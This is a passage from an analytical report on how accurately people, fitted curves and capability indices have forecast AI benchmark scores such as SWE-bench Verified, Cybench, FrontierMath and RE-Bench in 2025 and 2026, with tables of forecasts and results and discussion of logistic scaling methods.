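| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of about 10 points. A forecast of no change from the starting scores in the table would have missed by about 40. The median forecasts still tended to underestimate progress, with actual scores averaging about 6.5 points higher than forecast.

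Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but its text gives the result as 66.3%. A later correction to the table raised the result to 72.6%, which doubles the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The coverage figure for OSWorld may also predate the correction.

Coverage was good overall, with about 81% of the 80% intervals containing the result across the five benchmarks combined. However, only around two in five of the people who answered a question also gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The 684 intervals were also for only five outcomes. If one outcome had been very different, more than a hundred intervals could have changed from hits to misses.

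### Before and after o3

Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. People who responded after the announcement generally gave higher forecasts.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because its overall median of 40% pooled answers given before and after o3. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3 was around 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10 points above it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. With a different mix, the pooled median would probably have been further from the result.

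The people who answered early were off by about as much as the 2021 forecasters were on MATH. About a year before the end of 2025, o3's score of 24% was already above their median forecast for that date.

The later group may have forecast too high partly because different organizations did the testing. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, but Epoch AI ran the evaluation that settled the question, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who started from 24% therefore started about five points too high.

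### Why respondents missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI infers two likely reasons from the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some relied on a loose sense of how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that does well on hacking tasks might attract scrutiny, but the companies were more willing to report them than these respondents expected.

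The organisers had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 27 points above the record respondents were given. Adding 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. This assumes that respondents made their forecasts by adding points to the current record, and many may not have.

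Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents thought coding problems suited reasoning models especially well. Others noted that companies train their models specifically to do well on this benchmark, and that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. Some also argued that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is partly solved, so they would soon rise from the record of 72% towards a limit of around 90%.

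Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that flawed test items were limiting scores to 80%, and noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own tests. Chance may partly explain the result. Epoch AI doesn't think the error is a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

The starting score may explain another part of the error. The 72% was o3's reported 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues didn't count because it took the best of five attempts at each problem. Their rules allow a model one attempt, since a working programmer can't check several answers against hidden tests. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. A forecaster who started from 71.7% and predicted 88% expected a gain of about 16 points, while the actual gain from 62% was about 19. That forecaster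 would have overestimated the score but slightly underestimated the rate of progress. Some respondents instead started from 55%, the figure on the survey page before the organisers updated it.

### Results that are hard to compare

The RE-Bench forecast almost matched the result of 1.13, but that result comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks the question covered. The choice of tasks matters because their estimated maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the average maximum for the other five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini if someone had tested them, in which case the median forecast was too low.

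A few respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82. They may have disputed that estimate, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they hadn't considered it.

OSWorld changed during the year. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten about a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which also change. The score of 72.6% is almost the same as the 72.4% that computer science students achieved on the original tasks, but the two figures come from different versions of the test.

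Respondents disagreed a lot about OSWorld. Those with high forecasts thought it was an engineering problem that could be solved with time and effort, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, which language models did poorly. Epoch AI thinks the second view is overstated, because models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Few people probably knew this when they answered.

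Cybench has a smaller problem of the same kind. In a Planned Obsolescence post reviewing her forecasts, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic reproduced only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39, which gives the 82%. The missing task could have moved the score by only about two points, so it can't explain a 20-point error.

### Expecting too much from 2025

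Cotra recorded her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. A year later, she found that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast within days. She still finished third in the survey's ranking, so many of the other forecasters must have made larger errors or been more confident in their errors.

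She underestimated revenue, however, expecting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's median forecast was $16 billion, and only 57.7% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Part of the error again came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total nearer $6.4 billion. Even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion, so revenue also grew faster than people expected. Respondents overestimated public concern, by contrast. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

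Epoch AI's reviewer was among those who overestimated scores on FrontierMath, expecting in May 2025 that they would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The reviewer still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that solved all of these would score 75%. But these levels did not predict well which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The reviewer also thinks the sudden jump in scores with o3 influenced the forecast too much.

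The best-known high forecast of the year comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, published in April 2025. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the forecast was 10.5 points too high.

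The measured rate of progress depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project starts from 72%, so by its count models gained only 2.5 of the 13 points it had predicted. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an outside check, puts the record at around 65% when the forecast was published and the later best at 75%, so models made about half of the predicted gain. If the 72% came from o3's five attempts, comparing it with single-attempt scores makes progress look slower than it was.

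*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judges the forecast more favorably. It uses the 82% score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and calls this remarkably close and a month late. It also gives Opus 4.1 a score of 80% in August, well above the 74.5% in the AI Futures Project's own grading. A gap this large for the same model suggests a different testing method, such as sampling several answers and choosing among them. The forecast was too high under every count, by 3 to about 10 points.

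*AI 2027* also projected METR's time horizon on coding tasks at an 80% success rate. The group found that the actual horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from its April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error. The forecast should be scored against the published graph, since that is what readers could see at the time. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging the model itself.

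The AI Futures Project estimates that progress across all the quantities in the scenario has been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Few of these quantities are benchmark scores. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and others concern revenue, company valuations and how much AI speeds up research. The group prefers to average by category so that computing power doesn't dominate, which gives the 65% figure. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%.

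### The forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its benchmark questions include the doubling time of METR's time horizon and the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of harder problems that Epoch AI added in mid-2025. The announcement came out before the survey closed, so it contains no aggregate forecast.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has markets on both questions that use the survey's wording, and their odds are a rough substitute for the survey's medians. In February, the odds on *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64%, with a 4% chance of 90% or more. In March, the odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months. Manifold's traders may differ from the survey's respondents,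 so the survey's medians could be quite different.

Cotra published her forecasts on 14 January. They covered METR's horizon at a 50% success rate and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number. None of the questions in the table had resolved by early October 2026.

| Measure | Around the start of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
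| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 18.8% | about 64% (Manifold) | 97.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 (Cotra) | 167 |
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours (Cotra) | at least 16 hours |

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gives the starting score for Tier 4. The latest score comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch AI had released in June. The market's rules allow for an updated set of comparable difficulty. If the corrected set qualifies, the error will be at least +33 points, close to the 2022 error on MATH.

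The year looks much less surprising on Epoch AI's index, which put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, two points below Cotra's forecast with almost four months left. She had expected a score of 169 to correspond to about 80% on the easier FrontierMath tiers, where the record was 40.7% in December 2025. By June, Manifold traders saw a 99% chance of a score of at least 80% on those tiers. Forecasters can apparently be nearly right about a broad average of benchmarks in the same year that they are badly wrong about one of them.

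The time horizon question may never have a clear answer. Cotra's 80% interval is unavailable, but she put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. In early February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* forecast a slightly lower figure, with a median of about 20 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

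Her argument relied more on individual tasks than on the estimate. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few long tasks, METR has trouble distinguishing a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. In May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

In January, Cotra also listed ten practical tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but planning a wedding was still far off. She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were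 easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Whether forecasters improved

AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than Hypermind's first ones, and a shorter horizon can't explain the difference. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, while Hypermind's forecasters were forecasting nine months ahead when they missed the MATH score by 37.6 points.

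Self-selection could explain why AI Digest's respondents did well. Most of them followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, and such people will do well when benchmark progress is fast, even if they have no skill at forecasting. The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed at the end of 2025 gave forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro that were much too low, but the comparison is rough because nobody has asked both groups the same questions at the same time.

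Metaculus hosted copies of the survey's questions. In February 2025, the Metaculus estimates were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 52.3% for OSWorld, both lower than the survey's medians, and 62.3% for Cybench, about the same as the survey's. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) shows an estimate of 0.93 for RE-Bench, also lower than the survey's median. This is weak evidence that the survey attracted optimists, because only 16 people forecast RE-Bench and three or four forecast each of the others.

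The respondents who expected the fastest progress did not forecast most accurately. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmarks, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014 on a ranking where scores ran from about −6 to 2, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The first group had given higher forecasts on at least FrontierMath, so the two groups' predictions did differ. Nearly everyone in the survey expected human-level machines by 2040, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people who expect slow progress would have done.

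The AI Futures Project's staff did well overall, with three who shared their names placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast. Their worst benchmark errors were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted more progress than there was. This pattern is consistent with a general expectation of fast progress.

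Steinhardt offered two reasons for the better expert forecasts he saw in 2023. One was self-selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be more likely to be right than those who don't. He also guessed that the experts had put more effort into these forecasts, which were written down as numbers with a little money at stake, whereas his impression of experts a year earlier came from hallway conversations. More effort would be a real improvement, though more in how people made forecasts than in what they knew about AI.

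New information probably improved the accuracy of the 2025 survey more than effort or optimism did. Respondents who answered before o3 were recruited through the same channels as those who answered after it, and their FrontierMath forecasts were about 30 points too low. The main change in between was that OpenAI had published a score. Cotra's record is also evidence that forecasters haven't simply improved. Her forecasts were too high for 2025 and, by her own account, have been too low for 2026. A forecaster with no strong bias would be expected to make errors in both directions when progress varies a lot from year to year.

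## Predicting scores from compute, time and other benchmarks

Most of the forecasts described so far relied on people's judgement, even when they started from a trend. Another method is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it to predict the next one. This method is easy to check because anyone who fits the same kind of curve to the same data gets the same prediction. Its errors also help explain those of human forecasters. If the curve misses a result in the same direction as the forecasters, and by about as much, their attitudes to AI were probably not the main cause of their error.

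### From past scores to a forecast

The forecaster begins by choosing an input that rises as models improve, such as the computing power used in training, the release date, or a general measure of capability built from other benchmarks. The next step is to fit a curve that relates this input, x, to the score. Most people use a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

$$\hat y(x)=L+\frac{U-L}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

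L is the floor, the score a system would get by guessing. It is 25% on a test with four options per question and about zero on FrontierMath, where most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. U is the ceiling, and the score is halfway between L and U when x equals x₀. k sets how steeply the score rises there.

The forecast is the value of the fitted formula at a future x. To test the method, forecasters can refit the curve without the newest or strongest models and compare its predictions with those models' actual scores. A close match to the models used in the fit is only weak evidence that the method predicts well, because a curve with four parameters can pass near almost any short series of scores.

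Forecasters often fix the ceiling by assumption, and their choice can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose the record on an invented benchmark was 30% a year ago and is 50% today, and guessing scores zero. Under the logistic formula with time as x, ln[(y − L)/(U − y)] rises in a straight line. With a ceiling of 100%, this quantity was −0.85 a year ago and is 0 now, so in another year it will be 0.85, which corresponds to a score of 70%. The table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings.

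| Assumed ceiling | Forecast one year ahead | Forecast two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| 60% | 57.7% | 59.5% |

All three curves pass exactly through both past scores, so those scores can't show which ceiling is right. Two years out, the forecasts differ by 25 points.

The ceiling matters much less while scores are low. If the record had gone from 5% to 10%, the same three ceilings would give forecasts between 18% and 19% for the following year. But when scores are low, small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If today's score had been measured as 12% instead of 10%, which could easily happen by luck on a test of 100 items, the two-year forecast with a ceiling of 100% would rise from 33% to 48%.

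The ceiling on RE-Bench scores, where an expert's solution scores 1, is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, uses 1.5. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.67, and AI Digest's survey put it at 1.82. Epoch AI argues that the choice makes little difference when most scores are well below the ceiling, as they were when it made its projection. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is 75% of the lowest estimate of the ceiling but 62% of the highest.

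### Choosing the input

Training compute has the clearest causal link to performance. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

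Companies no longer publish the training compute of most of their best models. Developers also often train a small model for longer than is efficient, to make it cheaper to run, so models trained with equal compute can perform differently. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by calculating the least compute that could have produced an equally good model. Predicting a score for a particular date also requires a forecast of compute. Epoch AI expects the compute used in the largest training runs to keep growing four- to fivefold a year.

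Extrapolating from a curve fitted to one input also means assuming that everything else stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated MATH scores from model size, and their forecast was wrong because Minerva also had more technical training data and used repeated sampling.

Release dates are public for every model, but Pimpale and colleagues concede that a date has no inherent effect on performance. They use it as a proxy for better algorithms and more compute, so a curve fitted to dates predicts well only while the combined effect of algorithms and compute keeps growing at its past rate.

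### Averages and single tasks

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden used the results for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to extrapolate the scores of future models on several language tests. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) extended this approach with curves relating compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks.

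One reason is that errors on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose that a curve's typical error on a single task is 15 points and that the aggregate covers 25 tasks. If the errors were independent, the typical error of the average would be 15/√25, or 3 points. They are unlikely to be independent, because a new training method can raise scores on most tasks at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the average is

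$$15\sqrt{0.2+\frac{0.8}{25}}\approx 7.2\ \text{points},$$

and no number of extra tasks would bring it below 6.7.

Averaging across tasks also makes the curve smoother. A model's success on one task may jump from almost nothing to almost perfect over a small increase in compute. These jumps happen at different amounts of compute for different tasks, so the average rises gradually.

The forecasts for 2022 missed by much more on MATH than on MMLU. Part of the reason may be that MATH consists of competition problems, so a method that helps with one is likely to help with the rest, while MMLU covers many subjects. Two benchmarks are far too few to establish this, and MMLU scores also had less room to rise.

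### Predicting one score from others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues measured this tendency in 77 public models from 21 families, using their scores on eight benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, called PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

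Within a family of models, PC-1 rises in an almost straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which is why a single curve from compute to scores fits badly when it covers many of them. Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the three components as the input:

$$E\approx \frac{h}{1+e^{-(\beta^{\top}S+\alpha)}}$$

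E is a model's error rate on the target task, S holds the model's three component scores, and β and α are fitted weights. h, which is between 0.8 and 1, allows for correct answers by guessing.

Ruan and colleagues fitted this formula to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict the other 30. Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks emergent, meaning that models seemed to start succeeding at them suddenly at a certain scale. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute. Ruan and colleagues argue that the earlier studies included too few models, since a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump when only five points on it are plotted.

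They also report that their method precisely predicts GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) from the results of weaker models. They have much less evidence for this claim. They held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so the close match could be luck.

Researchers can also adjust a method, even without meaning to, until it does well on models they already have. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them on models released afterwards. By 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted scores on the emergent tasks well. Their predictions on other tasks were reasonable, except for models prompted without worked reasoning, where they were "a bit off" but still better than predictions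 from compute.

This is good evidence that scores on different benchmarks rise together in a stable way, but weaker evidence that the method can forecast a future record. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict any others, and nobody has those scores for a model that doesn't exist yet. The test also lasted only a few months and ended just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so developers had made the new models in much the same way as the old ones.

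### A curve and a crowd forecast the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues supply the missing step by forecasting general ability. They fit a straight line to the ability of frontier models (those that no earlier model had beaten) over time and extend it to a future date. They then convert the predicted ability into a benchmark score with a logistic curve fitted to all models.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability, PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Each forecasting method started from either compute or release date and predicted benchmark scores directly or through one of the ability measures, which gave six methods. They tested these on 38 models and six benchmarks by sorting the models by date, fitting each method to the earlier ones and predicting the next group. The table gives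 the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods use the release date to predict a measure of ability, then use that measure to predict the benchmark score. But each group contained few frontier models, and some test periods were only two months long. The test compares the six methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any would have beaten a forecast of no change.

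For the real forecasts, published in February 2025, they used Elo because almost every frontier model has a rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple set of tools and took METR's RE-Bench scores for eight models. They also made a "high-elicitation" forecast that included the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup.

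Their target date was January 2026, almost the same as that of AI Digest's survey, so the two can be compared.

| Benchmark | Simple tools | High elicitation | AI Digest survey | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the curve and the survey made nearly the same errors. Both were 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and they were 16 and 20 points too low on Cybench. (The introduction to the curve paper gives 85% for SWE-bench Verified instead of 87%, which would make the curve's error about 4 points.) Respondents' beliefs about how hard the Cybench tasks seem, or whether companies keep high scores quiet, probably don't explain most of their error, because the curve includes neither factor and was also too low. Both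 forecasts used some of the same past scores, which may have contributed to the errors in both.

On RE-Bench the survey was much more accurate than the curve, whose forecast was 0.40 too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast might be too conservative, because METR hadn't put much effort into getting the best results from the models. They also expected their forecasts to be too low in general, because the curve didn't account for reasoning models like o1. Scores were higher than forecast on two of the three benchmarks.

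Their best guess was that a score of 1 on RE-Bench would arrive around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score of 1.13, on five of the seven tasks, came about a year earlier than their best guess but inside the interval, which is almost eight years wide.

The forecasts for models with simple tools can't be checked against records, because developers' own scores come from much more elaborate setups. To check them, someone would have to run the models of January 2026 with the same simple tools.

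### Epoch AI's projection for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's report on 2030 uses simpler curves. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes the models that held the record at release, rescales their scores so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and fits a logistic curve to the scores by release date. It adds a 90% prediction interval and cautions that the real uncertainty is larger. It describes the projections as the minimum that AI will be able to do if scaling simply continues. The report covers only benchmarks on which models have already made progress.

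On FrontierMath's easier problems, Tiers 1–3, the forecast curve reached 70% in the first half of 2026. That looked bold at the time because the best single run by October 2025 had scored 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

In the same article, Epoch AI also looked ahead by counting the problems that any model had ever solved. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Across all of Epoch AI's runs of all models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with endless repetition. If the next models could reliably solve whatever earlier ones had solved occasionally, they would get most of the way to the projected score, so Epoch AI found the projection believable.

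The record on these tiers reached 40.7% in December. The comparison gets harder after that because Epoch AI found that many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI released a second version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 deleted in Tier 4.

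If a third of the original problems had no valid answer, a system couldn't have scored much above 67% on them without cheating, so the projected 70% was unattainable. On the corrected problems, the projection was probably about right or too low. By June, Manifold traders were almost certain that the score would reach 80% within the year, which suggests that models were already near or above that level. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the corrected Tier 4 problems, so it would probably score at least 70% on the easier ones.

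The errors also change what the October count means. If all the flawed problems were among the 43% that no model had solved, they made up about three-quarters of that group. Most of the apparent limit on the models' ability may therefore have been due to errors in the answer key.

Tier 4 scores rose even faster, but here too the two versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 Pro's 13%, a record when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported it, and the 18.8% at the start of 2026 were both on the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of them. If none of the 19 had been solvable, 18.8% of the original set would be about 30% of the valid problems. Even from 30%, the rise to 97.6% in September is very large. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September.

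Epoch AI claimed more broadly that simple extrapolation suggested benchmarks like these would be solved by 2030. The hardest part of FrontierMath took about a year. The projections are minimums, so this doesn't contradict them, and only slow progress could show them wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only part of the range of models, because weak models score no better than chance and strong ones all score near the top. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks, now 41, into one scale. Ajeya Cotra used it for one of her 2026 forecasts.

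*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and it relates them to the score by a logistic curve:

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a new model tested only on the second can still be placed on the same scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted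 scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A forecaster can also use the index to predict benchmark scores, by first predicting the index's value for a future date and then reading the expected score on each benchmark from that benchmark's curve. Pimpale and colleagues used the same two-step method with a different measure of ability. PC-1, a simpler index of the same kind, had the lowest error in their tests, at 8.2 points.

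Even a good forecast of the index can give a badly wrong forecast of the score. Epoch AI notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. FrontierMath Tier 4 seems to be such a benchmark. Around the start of 2026, the highest index value was 154 and the best Tier 4 score was 18.8%. In September they were 167 and 97.6%. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 0.40, so a rise in the index from 156 to 160 takes the score from about 34% to about 72%. The true slope is probably lower, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's problems between those dates and the models with the top scores may not have been the ones with the top index values.

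A forecaster in January couldn't have known the slope from the record alone. A curve through the same January point with a slope of 0.15 gives 62% when the index reaches 167, so a forecaster who used that slope could have predicted the index perfectly and still been 36 points too low on Tier 4. Traders on Manifold expected a similar score for the end of the year, with a median of about 64%, though they may have reasoned quite differently.

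A single scale also leaves out differences between models. In Ruan and colleagues' data, general ability left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and programming skill was especially important for predicting how well models worked as agents. Two models with the same index value can therefore have quite different scores on a coding benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats such differences as random noise around the curve, whose size depends on the benchmark. This is reasonable when all developers have similar priorities, but a company that trains its models specifically for coding will consistently score above the curve on coding tests.

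### The dispute over predictability

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores are predictable enough for any of these methods to work. Both sides mostly accept that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as training compute rises. They disagree about whether benchmark scores improve just as smoothly as loss falls.

Scores are hard to predict partly because of how benchmarks mark answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the chance of a correct final answer rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues showed that sudden jumps in ability can depend on the marking scheme, and that progress may look smooth under a different one. This helps explain the jumps but doesn't help forecasters much, because forecasting questions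 are settled by the official score.

Multiple-choice tests have their own version of the problem, which Schaeffer and other colleagues studied in 2024. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 35%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong options get 25%, 20% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 15% and 10%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options, as well as the probability of the right answer. Over many questions some of these effects average out, which is another reason aggregates are easier to forecast.

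In a 2025 empirical study, Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark tasks extrapolate reliably, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The same paper cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on benchmarks. It tries to predict which of two models will do better, which is easier than predicting either model's score. This helps a developer choose between designs, but it can't forecast next year's record score.

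Other researchers have replied that the two-stage calculation is the weak point. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, with good results. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt as a second input, and reports that the formula works on held-out models whose training compute spans three orders of magnitude.

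These successes are compatible with Lourie and colleagues' finding, since even a minority of reliable laws can supply many good examples. Most also come from comparisons in which the researchers control how the models are made or use closely related ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) associates reliable extrapolation with such controlled settings. Outside them, training after the main run can change benchmark scores substantially without changing the compute figure used in the formula. The paper also cites evidence that training models on the test task makes their scores look more predictable.

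*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can fit every task, because some scores rise steadily, some level off and some get worse as models grow. It replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the scores of many earlier models during training. On 66 tasks the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves.

The network cuts the error by 44%, but the errors of both methods are small compared with the 16 points by which Pimpale and colleagues' curve missed on Cybench. Predicting the scores of particular open models from their own earlier results, as the network does, is easier than forecasting a record, which has to cover systems that don't exist yet, with training methods and tools that nobody has tried. A logistic curve is off by less than four points on average in the easier task, so its shape is unlikely to account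 for most of the 16-point error on Cybench.

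## Language models as predictors of benchmark scores

A fitted curve needs past scores, either on the benchmark itself or on related ones. A language model can also use written information, such as what the test items ask for or how a new method works. Researchers have tested language models on several kinds of prediction, and it's easy to mistake success on one for success on another:

- To estimate an existing score, the predictor guesses how a known model did on a test, without seeing the result.
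- To compare research ideas, it reads about two methods and picks the one that will score higher.
- To forecast a record, it predicts the best score that any system will reach by a future date.

The forecasts described so far, whether from experts, crowds or curves, were nearly always of record scores. Most of the evidence about language models as predictors concerns existing scores and research ideas.

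### Estimating a score from a description

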